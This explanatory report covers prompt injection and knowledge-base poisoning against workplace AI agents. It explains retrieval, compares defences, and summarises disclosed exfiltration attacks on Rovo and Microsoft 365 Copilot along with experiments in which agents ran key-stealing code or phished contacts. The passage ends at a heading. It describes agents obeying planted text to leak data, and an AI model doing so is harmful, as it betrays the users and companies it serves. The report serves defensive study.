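# Poisoned pages in company knowledge bases: provenance, approval workflows and filtering of instruction-like text

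## How a page in a shared knowledge base reaches an AI agent

A knowledge base is a store of documents that many people can write to and an AI system can search, such as a company wiki, a shared drive or a ticket archive. Companies connect these stores to agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to open files, send messages or change records. The connection usually works by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique from 2020. Software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, so the model can answer from internal documents that were not in its training data. Anyone who can write a page can therefore put text in front of the agent. Security researchers call this poisoning the knowledge base when the aim is to mislead or command the agent.

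A company can respond by recording who wrote or changed each document, when, and through which channel it arrived (the document's provenance). It can require a reviewer to accept a page or an edit before it is published (an approval workflow). It can also filter out text that is phrased as a command or directed at an AI system (instruction-like text), or rank it lower in search results (down-ranking).

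### A question about travel expenses

Suppose a payroll clerk asks her company's agent how to claim travel expenses. The wiki search returns the finance department's official page, which is long and three years old, and a short guide to travel claims that a contractor added last week.

The contractor's guide is accurate except for one paragraph, which comes in two versions. The order version tells AI systems to send a salary file to an outside address. The false-fact version, which gives AI systems no orders, states that finance has moved all claims to a new web form. The form actually belongs to the contractor and collects bank details.

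### From upload to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 studies and divides the path from document to answer into six stages: raw sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the context, generation, and delivery of the response. The contractor's guide passes through all six.

Uploading a page takes little effort. Microsoft's documentation for 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, describes an index that starts without an administrator. Once a day, the service adds new documents from shared sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for company files. It indexes changes to already indexed documents immediately. On such a system, a new guide might wait a day before the agent could find it, while a paragraph added to an existing page would be searchable almost at once.

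Next, software extracts the text from a PDF, Word file or web page as plain characters, usually discarding colour, size and layout. Text in the same colour as its background is invisible on the displayed page but is extracted like any other text. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) includes this case in its threat model, where a document arrives through a legitimate channel and contains instructions that human reviewers cannot see but the language model can read.

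The software then splits the text into chunks, which it indexes and retrieves separately. It may split at a fixed length, at headings, or where the subject changes, often with some overlap between neighbouring chunks. Larger chunks keep more of the context around the relevant sentence but take up more of the model's input. Chunking can also separate text from its provenance, because a chunk does not include the page's author, date and edit history unless the software copies them onto it.

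An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When the clerk types her question, the same kind of model converts that too. The retriever, the component that picks candidate chunks from the whole store, then compares the question's vector with those of the chunks. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors q and d:

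cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that both vectors point the same way. For a toy example with three numbers per vector, let the question be (3, 4, 0), the official page (4, 3, 0), the contractor's guide (3, 4, 1) and the canteen menu (0, 3, 4). The official page scores 24/25 = 0.96, the guide about 0.98 and the menu 12/25 = 0.48. The guide ranks first because its subject and wording are closest to the question, and the formula does not account for a page's truth, age or authority.

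Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads each candidate chunk together with the question and reorders the list. Workplace products also use other signals. Microsoft, for example, combines similarity with keyword matching and information about the user's close colleagues. Only the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, reach the model. With k = 2, the clerk's agent receives the guide and the official page but not the canteen menu. *MIRAGE* (2025), a paper on poisoning such systems, treats getting into the top-k as an attacker's first obstacle, since a planted page has no effect otherwise.

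Finally, the software joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and the chosen chunks into one prompt, usually with some marker between the parts. The model continues this text with either an answer, which the clerk reads and judges, or a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out, often without anyone checking it. The software then adds the result of the call to the prompt and runs the model again, so a paragraph from the agent's first search can still influence what it does several steps later.

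### Why a model can obey a retrieved sentence

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker could type a database command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is a command and which part is a value, whatever the value contains. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this solution does not work for language models. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one, with no equivalent of the database's fixed division between command and value.

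Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands inside documents, or mark the retrieved text so that it stands out. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but he describes them as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

In the expenses example, the official page consists largely of commands: attach the receipts, use the right form, submit within the deadline. The clerk wants the agent to pass these on, and to follow them if she has asked it to file the claim for her. A model that ignored every imperative sentence in a retrieved page would therefore be of little use for questions about procedure. The agent needs to know whose commands it should accept, and the wording of a sentence is a poor guide to that.

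*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. In this attack, someone leaves instructions in material that a model later retrieves for somebody else. Researchers had previously mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper compares processing untrusted retrieved text to running untrusted program code, and its taxonomy of consequences covers data theft, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. They found that instructions on a web page could affect the model in a browser's sidebar even when the user could not see those instructions. These were qualitative demonstrations on the systems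 of early 2023, so they show how the attack works but not how often it would succeed against a current model.

### Who can write to the store

The word "internal" suggests a closed circle of authors. A typical store has a wider one:

- Employees, most of whom can edit far more pages than their work requires.
- Contractors and partner firms. Microsoft notes that a company's permissions can extend to people outside it, for instance through shared channels in Teams, its chat program.
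- Customers, whose support tickets and product reviews often feed the same index. They need no account on the wiki.
- Outside sources that a connector synchronises into the index, such as another firm's documentation or a public website.
- Anyone who has taken over an employee's account. Here the record of authorship shows a trusted name and is wrong.
- Agents themselves. Greshake and colleagues already described a model that writes an injected instruction into a memory shared with other applications, and Xu and colleagues list several later attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to affect its later searches, plans or actions.

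The last route needs some care in any scheme that relies on provenance. If the clerk's agent summarises the contractor's guide and saves the summary to the wiki, the new page may carry the clerk's name or the agent's, with no mention of the contractor.

Research on poisoning often assumes an attacker with less access than a colleague would have. *Confundo* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the target system, cannot query it, and can only prepare documents for it to take in. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), the attacker knows the type of retriever and the model family, but has no access to the model's weights or to its activity while it runs. This attacker typically adds one to five documents, against a retrieval set of ten. A contractor with a login to the same agent is better placed than either attacker, because he can ask about travel expenses himself and see whether his guide comes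 up.

### Whose permissions apply

Workplace assistants check permissions. Microsoft, for example, limits Copilot's retrieval to content that the current user may access. This protects confidentiality, since a contractor without access to salary data cannot get it by asking. But the check covers only the reader's access, so it does not limit what a page's author can get the assistant to do once someone with greater access retrieves the page.

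In the order version of the example, the contractor has no right to open the payroll folder, but the clerk does, and her agent works with her rights. If the agent obeys the planted paragraph, it opens the folder for the contractor. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to Copilot, with an attacker who can share a document but has no access to the victim's other files. AppOmni, a security company, reports that ServiceNow's Now Assist agents also run by default with the rights of the user who started the interaction. According to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended, though it did extend its documentation of the risk.

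David C recommends a rule that would remove the mismatch, taken from an exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading the contractor's guide, the clerk's agent would lose access to the payroll folder. The rule depends on reliable provenance, since the software has to identify the party. It could also make an agent much less useful in a shared wiki, where a senior reader's question will often bring up pages by people with fewer rights than hers.

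### Orders and false statements

The retriever treats the two versions of the guide the same way. The definition of poisoning in *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) covers both. The attacker adds a small set of crafted documents to the original knowledge base D, turning it into D′ = D ∪ D_poi, and leaves the retriever and the model unchanged. The two versions differ in their effect when the model reads the chunk. Indirect prompt injection tries to change what the model does; *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as hijacking the model's control flow. False-fact poisoning corrupts the documents, while the model still does its job of reporting what they contain.

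RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested a false report with and without instructions to the AI, using a small invented company. A sales director asked Copilot about jacket sales. The company's knowledge base held a genuine report showing growth and a fake one, by a junior saleswoman, showing losses. The researchers judged that the false report alone failed as an attack, because Copilot presented both reports with links and the director would presumably have become suspicious. When the fake also told Copilot which sources to use, Copilot answered from it and left out the genuine report. This is one scenario on a 2024 product, and it probably understates what a plain falsehood can do. The false report failed because Copilot also showed the true one. If no official page exists, or it isn't among the top-k retrieved results, the reader sees no contradiction.

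This distinction determines which defences can help, even in principle. The table also includes a defence not yet described, information-flow control, which means labelling data by how much the company trusts it and limiting what an agent may do based on untrusted data.

| Defence | Against an order to the agent | Against a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Yes, if the system gives less power to text from weakly trusted authors | Yes, if the model or the reader can prefer the official source |
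| Approval workflow | Yes, if the reviewer sees the text that the indexer extracts | Yes, if the reviewer knows the subject well enough to spot the error |
| Filtering or down-ranking instruction-like text | Yes | No, since the text contains no order to detect |
| Information-flow control | Yes, for actions; the written answer may still suffer | In part: it can block a payment to an untrusted account, but a person may still act on a wrong answer |

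### Where a company can intervene

Before publication, a reviewer can read the whole page, ask its author why it exists and notice that finance never announced a new form. Reviewing every edit takes staff time, but a rule that covered only new pages would miss later changes, which reach an index like Microsoft's faster than new pages do.

During indexing, software processes the text extracted from a page, including characters readers cannot see. It can scan each version of the page once, attach the author and channel to every chunk, or refuse whole sources. Because indexing happens before anyone asks a question, the software cannot use the asker or the question to check whether a passage is out of place in a particular answer.

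At retrieval, the system has the question, the user's permissions and the other candidate chunks. It can drop a suspicious chunk, lower its score, or remove the agent's access to tools for the rest of the task. It must do this while the user waits, and it may have only a fragment of the page to check.

Researchers have studied these points unevenly. Xu and colleagues assign 42 of the 64 attack papers in their survey to poisoning before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers to the corresponding layer, which covers knowledge base integrity, provenance and repair. Most of the other defence papers deal with a store that already contains the planted page.

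## Reported attacks on workplace assistants

Since 2024, security firms have published demonstrations in which planted text made a workplace assistant pass company data to an unauthorized person, which security researchers call exfiltration. The researchers usually write the planted instructions, act as the employee who uses the assistant, and then check their own server's log for the data. Most of these demonstrations ran on commercial products with the supplier's safeguards in place, so they are better evidence about those products than experiments on purpose-built test systems.

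### An uploaded file in Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is the AI assistant of Atlassian, the company behind the wiki Confluence and the ticket system Jira. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, which the AI security firm published on 5 August 2026, sets out an attack in four steps:

1. An employee who wants to tidy up her team's Jira tickets finds a guide to the task online and uploads it to Rovo. The file contains concealed instructions, which Rovo can read and she cannot see.
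2. She asks Rovo to organise the tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence for relevant material.
3. Following the instructions in the file, Rovo adds the contents of tickets and wiki pages to the end of a web address on the attacker's site. It then opens that address with its URL-retrieval tool.
4. The attacker's server logs the full address of the request, as web servers normally do, and the attacker reads the company's data in the log.

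Rovo did not ask for approval before opening the address. An employee who returned to the chat would see suggested ticket updates but no sign that anything had left the company.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News disputes the label, because the victim still has to give Rovo the file and make a request. PromptArmor did show that the outgoing step needs no separate approval. In a shared wiki, the victim would not need to upload anything, because the assistant's own search fetches the page, but the page would have to rank among the top-k results. PromptArmor says that the source of the instructions makes no difference, and names support tickets, web pages and connected third-party services as alternatives to the upload. That is plausible, since text from all of them ends up in the same prompt. However, the published demonstration starts from a file the user provided,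 so it did not test whether the assistant would retrieve a planted page.

The attack also worked with web search switched off, according to PromptArmor. Atlassian lets administrators stop Rovo from searching public websites across their whole organisation. PromptArmor says this setting does not remove the separate tool that opens a search result, and that Rovo used that tool to contact the attacker's site. The Hacker News reports that Atlassian's page on the setting does not specify whether it covers a request that Rovo composes and fetches on its own. The Hacker News attributes the bypass to PromptArmor alone, with no independent reproduction.

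PromptArmor traces the flaw to a missing check, which allowed Rovo to open an address it had put together during the task. The address contained text from the company's tickets, unlike the address of an ordinary search result, which exists before the employee asks her question. Refusing to open addresses that Rovo had put together itself would have blocked this route. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from addresses in its own output, which is another common way for data to leak, but it did not demonstrate a complete attack by that route.

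PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the firm two days later and assigned a case number. PromptArmor followed up on 4 June and 29 July but says it heard nothing further. It then published its findings, warning that Rovo remained vulnerable. The Hacker News found no update as of 8 August, and neither Atlassian nor PromptArmor appears to have announced a fix since. Without a public statement from Atlassian, customers cannot tell whether the route is still open.

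Customers can limit who uses Rovo and what it can reach, but they have no patch to install because it runs on Atlassian's servers. The Hacker News describes controls that block Rovo for particular apps and, on the Enterprise plan, for particular groups of users. On a site with several products from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as any one of those products has Rovo enabled. Rovo is on by default on the Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, so an administrator has to act to reduce the exposure.

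PromptArmor's attack worked within Atlassian's permission system, so Rovo could send out only what the signed-in employee was allowed to read. That may still be a large part of the company's records if the employee's account reaches Jira, Confluence and several connected services.

### Instructions in a link

Two days after PromptArmor's article, another security firm, Varonis, published *RovoBlast* (2026), which describes a different attack on the same assistant. A link to Rovo's chat page could contain a prewritten question, which Rovo ran as soon as the page opened. An attacker could put instructions in such a link and send it by email or chat. If a signed-in employee clicked on it, Rovo treated the attacker's text as a question from her.

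*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* describes how loacker extracted a private API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another, from a Confluence page. Rovo put the key into the address of an image on the attacker's server and then tried to view the image. The same technique worked on Jira and on data from connected SharePoint and Outlook accounts. loacker reported the flaw to Atlassian on 4 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform on which companies receive and pay for vulnerability reports. The report received a $6,000 reward in January 2026, and Atlassian deployed a fix on 8 July, about eight months after the report.

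Both attacks make Rovo send Confluence and Jira data to an outside server, but the July fix may not have stopped both. The Hacker News points out that neither disclosure establishes whether the fix affected instructions inside files. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after the fix. If the firm repeated its test before publishing, the fix did not stop the attack that uses files.

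Varonis had already found a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes how a single click on a link containing search instructions for Copilot could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, Microsoft has fixed the flaw and customers did not need to do anything.

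RovoBlast and SearchLeak both deliver their instructions through a link rather than a page in the knowledge base. Recording the author of every wiki page, reviewing every edit and filtering every document would not stop an employee from clicking on such a link. The two attacks are therefore weak evidence about poisoned pages. They are still relevant to how data leaves the company, because an assistant that has accepted a stranger's instructions needs some way to send the data out, whether the instructions came from a link or a document.

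### Planted wiki pages and support tickets

The published scenario closest to the contractor's travel guide is in *RAG Poisoning in enterprise knowledge sources* (Gojsalić, October 2024). In this hypothetical case, Alice and Bob work at a company that has connected an AI assistant to Confluence. Alice manages locked pages that contain API keys. Bob cannot open them, but he can edit one page in the same part of the wiki. He adds sentences containing words he expects to be on the locked pages, so that a question about infrastructure will retrieve his page and hers. He also adds an instruction telling the assistant to produce an image with the API key in its file name.

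Alice later asks the assistant about infrastructure. It works with her permissions, so it may read both her page and Bob's, and its answer may include a link or image reference that contains the key. In Gojsalić's account, the key reaches Bob once Alice clicks the link or opens the retrieved material. The attack works only if a single search returns both the instruction and the secret. It is more likely to work on an agent that can run further searches, because an instruction found in one search can send the agent looking for the secret in the next, much as Rovo searched Jira and Confluence after receiving the poisoned file.

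Gojsalić calls the example hypothetical, but also reports that Probe, an automated testing product from his company SplxAI, carried out the same scenario. He does not name any commercial assistant as vulnerable or report a response from Atlassian. This case is the closest match to an insider writing to a company wiki, but it has weaker support than the attacks by link or email, which suppliers acknowledged and fixed. The ConfusedPilot attack also came from an insider with ordinary access, but the company was invented.

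A support ticket lets someone without an employee account write to the store. In June 2025 Cato Networks, a network security company, published an attack on Atlassian's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Willison quotes the steps in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*. An outsider submits a ticket containing instructions. An employee then uses an AI feature on the ticket, perhaps to summarise it, and the model follows the instructions with the employee's privileges. It either posts internal data in the ticket, where the outsider can read it, or alters records inside the company.

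Willison did not know whether Atlassian had responded with a fix, and he doubted it could fix much. The server read private data, took in text from strangers and could post replies that those strangers would see. He regards any system that does all three as insecure by design, and he recommended that a person confirm any reply an attacker could read before the assistant posts it.

The defences are not equally effective against Bob and the outsider. The company already knows that a customer wrote the ticket, so a provenance label would be accurate and easy to attach. Approving tickets in advance is less practical, because a support desk has to accept complaints from people it doesn't know. Bob's page carries the name of a real colleague, so a label that only separated insiders from outsiders would mark it as trusted. But a reviewer who read his edit would have good reason to ask why a wiki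 page contained instructions about API keys.

### Email and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Email is a simpler route for attackers because anyone with an employee's address can add text to that employee's mailbox. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in mid-June 2025, used this route. The attacker sent a message with hidden instructions, which Copilot could come across when the employee later asked it to do something else. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Copilot put the stolen data in the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the attempt to load the image sent the data there. According to TechRadar, Microsoft has since restricted where the browser may load images from.

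The same research team returned to Copilot a year later, after Cato had bought its employer, Aim Security. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three more attacks that start with an email. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that Copilot has to process the email as part of a normal request, so the attacks still depend on the employee using the assistant.

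Each attack sent the data out in a different way:

- Copilot put confidential information into an image address. Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image and so passed the information to the attacker's server.
- Copilot created a file containing an address with the information in it. One of Microsoft's background services then visited the address. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
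- Copilot ran program code that sent the information directly. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no outgoing network access.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that in the attack with generated files, the data could leak after the employee had finished the chat, because the background service worked on files saved to OneDrive or SharePoint. An employee watching the conversation would not have seen the leak.

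Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026. It closed the sandbox route on 17 September, the route through generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. Each attack alone was enough to expose emails, documents and financial information that the employee was allowed to read. The researchers did not demonstrate all three running together.

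ReLeak got past Microsoft's existing protections against instructions in retrieved content. TechRadar quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. Similarly, loacker had avoided an explicit request for data and framed the task as help with an image. Such wording is hard to filter because genuine pages about procedure are written the same way. These cases establish only that some wordings got through, not how many others Microsoft's filter stopped.

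### How the data gets out

Most of these attacks, like the one on Rovo, put the data into a web address. The attacker receives the data as soon as a program opens the address, even if the page doesn't exist.

An attack that uses images requires even less of the assistant, which only has to write an image's address in its answer. Many chat programs accept Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which an image is written as its address. The chat window then loads the image without anyone clicking.

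*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, recalls 2023 reports to OpenAI and Microsoft about chatbots leaking data through web addresses. Microsoft responded that May with a content security policy for Bing Chat, which tells the browser which sites it may load content from. OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem at the time, according to the post, but published a paper on preventing such leaks nearly three years later.

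A content security policy stops the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it may not stop a permitted site from doing so on the browser's behalf. SearchLeak exploited this gap by making Copilot's answer briefly display an image whose address pointed to Bing's search-by-image feature, which the policy allowed. Bing then fetched the image from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data, according to SC Media. One of the ReLeak attacks, which Cato reported weeks after Varonis published SearchLeak, also went through Bing, so a company could not assume that the fix for one route through Bing had closed the others.

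Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of external communication the "lethal trifecta". Varonis accepts the idea but notes that the assistant in SearchLeak had no direct internet access, so the means of communication may belong to some other service that the assistant can trigger. Varonis compares eleven attacks by how the instructions came in and how the data went out. Grouped by entry point, they look like this:

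| Entry point | Attacks | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| A link containing a prompt | Reprompt, RovoBlast, SearchLeak, CometJacking | URL fetching, Rovo's research agent, a request through Bing, or an external address |
| An email | EchoLeak, Superhuman, ShadowLeak | A relay through Teams or SharePoint, a request to a Google form, or the agent's browsing tool |
| A document | Antigravity, AgentFlayer | An outside service that receives web requests, or an image on Microsoft's Azure storage |
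| A code repository | GitLab Duo | A Markdown image |
| A public form for sales enquiries | ForcedLeak | An expired domain that the content security policy still allowed |

AgentFlayer (2025) is one of the two attacks that began with a poisoned document. It got past a check for unsafe URLs and sent the data out through an image URL on Azure, a Microsoft service that a company might well have permitted.

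None of the eleven attacks began with a page in a company wiki, although Varonis lists knowledge base entries as a possible entry point. Researchers may have tried links and emails first because an outsider can send them without an account, and a supplier is more likely to pay for a flaw that any stranger can use. The table is therefore a poor guide to which entry points are most dangerous inside a company.

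Blocking the ways an assistant can send data out protects a company even when it hasn't noticed the poisoned page, and works the same way when the malicious instructions are in files, emails or links. Varonis recommends switching off unneeded browsing agents and automation, disconnecting unused services, and keeping legal, personnel and financial records out of Rovo's reach. These measures make the assistant less useful, since it can't answer questions about personnel records, for example, without access to them.

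An attack can do harm without sending data outside the company. In the support-ticket attack, the model could alter a record, and in ConfusedPilot, the sales director received a wrong answer based on a false report inside the company. When data leaves in a ticket reply, it uses the support desk's normal channel, so blocking unfamiliar web addresses would not stop it.

### Evidence of malicious use

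Researchers carried out the attacks described so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten indirect prompt injections that Forcepoint, a security company, reported in April 2026. Other people had planted them on the public web. Some were fairly harmless. One claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and another told them to credit a particular person with the content and recommend him for consulting work.

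Others were aimed at more serious actions. One was meant to make a coding agent delete files and directories. Another gave instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, including a link and the steps to follow. Mayur Sewani, a researcher at Forcepoint, thinks the payment instructions are too specific to be just a test and that their author meant an agent to carry them out. He also notes that the risk depends on the agent's privileges, ranging from low for an agent that only summarises pages to high for one that can make payments or run commands.

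A third injection contained a demand for a secret API key and an instruction to the agent not to reveal "the flag". In security competitions, a flag is the hidden text that contestants have to find, so the page may have belonged to an exercise. If so, it is weak evidence of an attempted theft.

The survey shows that people outside research teams have put instructions for agents on public pages. It describes attempts but no case in which an agent made the payment or deleted the files. Several injections used stock phrases that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions or openly address it as a language model. A filter can look for such phrases fairly easily. These phrases are much cruder than the business requirements in ReLeak, perhaps because someone writing for any agent that visits the page cannot test the wording against a particular product.

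Criminals seem increasingly interested in such attacks. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools for use against AI agents. A tool under development is still some way from a successful theft, and a public web page is easier to plant than a page in a private wiki.

None of these disclosures or press reports describes a confirmed malicious attack through a company's internal wiki. Neither Rovo disclosure reports use against a real organisation, though The Hacker News cautions that this does not rule out undiscovered attacks. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the chat kept no visible trace of the leak. Varonis observes that actions under a legitimate user's identity blend in with routine work, so a victim could easily miss an attack unless it kept and examined detailed logs of the assistant's requests.

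### How far to rely on the finders

Most of the firms behind these disclosures sell protection against the problem they describe. PromptArmor's article ends with an advertisement for its monitoring service, SplxAI used its own testing product to reproduce the Confluence scenario, and Varonis and Cato also sell security software. This gives them a reason to choose alarming cases and labels such as "zero-click". Press coverage can exaggerate the threat further. TechRadar's headline attributes ReLeak to hackers and calls it a "campaign", although the article describes work by security researchers and reports no known victims.

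Technical findings can be accurate even when their source has a commercial interest, and a supplier's response can help to check them. Atlassian paid for the RovoBlast report and changed its service. Microsoft patched all three ReLeak flaws and published a high severity rating (8.6 out of 10) for the sandbox flaw. Both companies had reason to reject a report they could not confirm. The uploaded-file attack on Rovo has no comparable confirmation, since a case number shows only that Atlassian received the report. PromptArmor's report is still a credible account of its own test because it includes detailed steps and server logs.

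Confirming a flaw does not show how often an attack would work. A researcher looking for a vulnerability needs only one success, and the published version may be the best of many attempts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cato used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts for ReLeak. Using agents makes it easy to try many wordings and keep the ones that succeed. An attack that worked in nine trials out of ten and one that worked once in a thousand could both lead to the same patch. To compare attacks or measure how much a defence helps, researchers have to set the attack and the documents in advance, repeat the trial, and count failures as well as successes.

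## Experiments on whether planted text is retrieved and obeyed

An order planted in a knowledge base takes effect only if four things happen in turn. The retriever returns the page as a candidate (R), and the reranker keeps it in the top-k (K). The model then obeys the text (O), and the surrounding software permits the action the model asks for (A). The chance of a successful attack is a product of conditional probabilities:

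P(success) = P(R) × P(K | R) × P(O | R, K) × P(A | R, K, O)

The bar means "given", so P(O | R, K) is the chance that the model obeys a text that has already reached it.

Invented numbers for the contractor's travel guide show how these rates combine. Suppose the retriever returns the guide for 80% of questions about travel expenses, the reranker keeps it in 60% of those cases, the model then obeys it 5% of the time, and the software allows half of the model's attempts to send the salary file. The chance of a leak is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2% per question, and halving any one rate would halve it. If employees ask 200 such questions a year and each is an independent trial, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰⁰, or about 91%. That is probably too high, because the trials resemble one another and a page that has already failed fifty times with this model is likely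 to fail again.

All four factors have to come from the same attack on the same system. One study's retrieval rate shouldn't be multiplied by another's obedience rate, because wording that helps a page rank well may also affect how likely the model is to obey it. For the false-fact version of the guide, the third factor is the chance that the model repeats the statement, and the fourth is the chance that the clerk acts on it.

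### Getting into the top five

*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024; USENIX Security 2025), was an early experiment on poisoned retrieval that dealt with false facts. The researchers wrote a misleading text for a particular question and, in the simpler version of the attack, put the question itself in front of the text so that the retriever would find it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), reports a 58% success rate for this method with a single planted document, on general-knowledge questions answered by Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

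Chang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary search would retrieve a planted instruction, as opposed to a false fact. Many earlier tests of indirect prompt injection had skipped this step by placing the malicious text directly in front of the model, or by having the user ask for "the latest email" when that email was the malicious one. The researchers used eleven public collections for testing search engines, including medical abstracts, financial questions and encyclopaedia entries, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They chose 100 questions for each collection and planted one item per question, which ordered the model to give a fixed answer whatever the user had asked. They then checked whether the item was among the top five results. Their attacker could not read the collection or inspect the embedding model, but could submit text to that model and see the resulting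 vectors.

The planted order never reached the top five results in any collection on its own, but it almost always did after the researchers added a short prefix optimised for the question. On seven of the eleven collections, a prefix of five to ten tokens was enough for near-perfect retrieval. On the two hardest, MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (debate arguments), a longer prefix typically brought the retrieval rate above 80%. Copying the question in front of the order worked less well, reaching only about 20% on ArguAna.

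A planted item p gets into the top-k for a question q when it is closer to the question than the k-th best genuine document:

cos(q, p) > cₖ(q)

Here cₖ(q) is that genuine document's similarity to the question. In the earlier toy example, the official travel page scored 0.96 and the canteen menu 0.48. A planted page therefore has to score above 0.48 to be retrieved when k = 2, and above 0.96 when k = 1.

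Chang and colleagues call the right-hand side the competition level, and it explains their results better than collection size does. In a collection of nutrition and medical documents where the attack never failed, the average level was about 0.64. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A question that many genuine documents answer well is harder to attack. In a company, attacks would therefore be easier on minor subjects, such as travel claims, that have one official page and little else.

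The finding that plain orders never surface is only partly reassuring, because the planted text had nothing to do with the question. The contractor's guide is about travel expenses and would rank well without an optimised prefix. But if the software cuts the guide into chunks, the search will find the order only if its chunk also contains enough text about travel.

The study covers eight embedding models, but the researchers compared all eight on only one collection, of financial questions. The attack got planted text into the top five results every time with seven of the models and 90% of the time with OpenAI's. Larger and newer models were no safer. But a prefix made for one model often failed on another. Prefixes made for the other seven worked at most 30% of the time against OpenAI's model, so an attacker needs to know or guess which model the company uses.

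The researchers also tried three defences at the retrieval stage: rewording the user's question, rejecting text that a language model finds improbable, and blanking out random words. Rewording reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most collections, and none of the three gave lasting protection. The researchers did not test a reranker or a search that combines similarity with keywords, although workplace products commonly use both.

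### What an agent did with a planted email

To test a complete attack, Chang and colleagues used the Enron emails, a public archive of real company correspondence. They took one employee's mailbox, had a language model write ten questions the employee might ask, and planted one malicious email per question. The agent could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send messages and run code. They repeated each test five times.

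One setup used a single agent for all the work, and the other used a coordinating agent that divided it among specialists, one of which ran code. The attack's most serious goal was to make the system run a program that copied the user's SSH keys, files that let a person log in to other computers. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In every row, the planted email reached the top five in 98% to 100% of searches.

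| Attacker's goal | Setup | Prefix only | Prefix and copied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | One agent | 92% | 98% |
| Put a phishing link in an email the agent writes | One agent | 66% | 84% |
| Give a fixed answer | One agent | 2% | 16% |
| Run code that steals SSH keys | One agent | 4% | 2% |
| Run code that steals SSH keys | Several agents | 72% | 80% |

Retrieval was almost constant, so the differences come from the later steps. GPT-4o rarely ran suspicious code after seeing the email that contained it, but it readily sent links to everyone in the address book, perhaps because sending email was part of its normal work.

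The success rate for stealing keys may have jumped from 2% to 80% because, in the second setup, the agent that ran the code received it from another agent and never saw the email or the user's question. Chang and colleagues suggest that it treated the code as a colleague's work. They also had to adapt the malicious text to the second setup, so adding agents may not explain the whole increase. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the rate with several agents was only 36% to 42%. The tests used ten questions and one mailbox, and the model is two years old, so these rates are a poor estimate of the danger from a current assistant. They do show that an attack that rarely works on a single agent may work when one agent passes work to another.

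In three of the four single-agent tasks, putting a copy of the question before the planted instruction was enough to get the text into the top five search results every time, without an optimised prefix. A small mailbox has few other documents competing for those places.

### Passing a reranker

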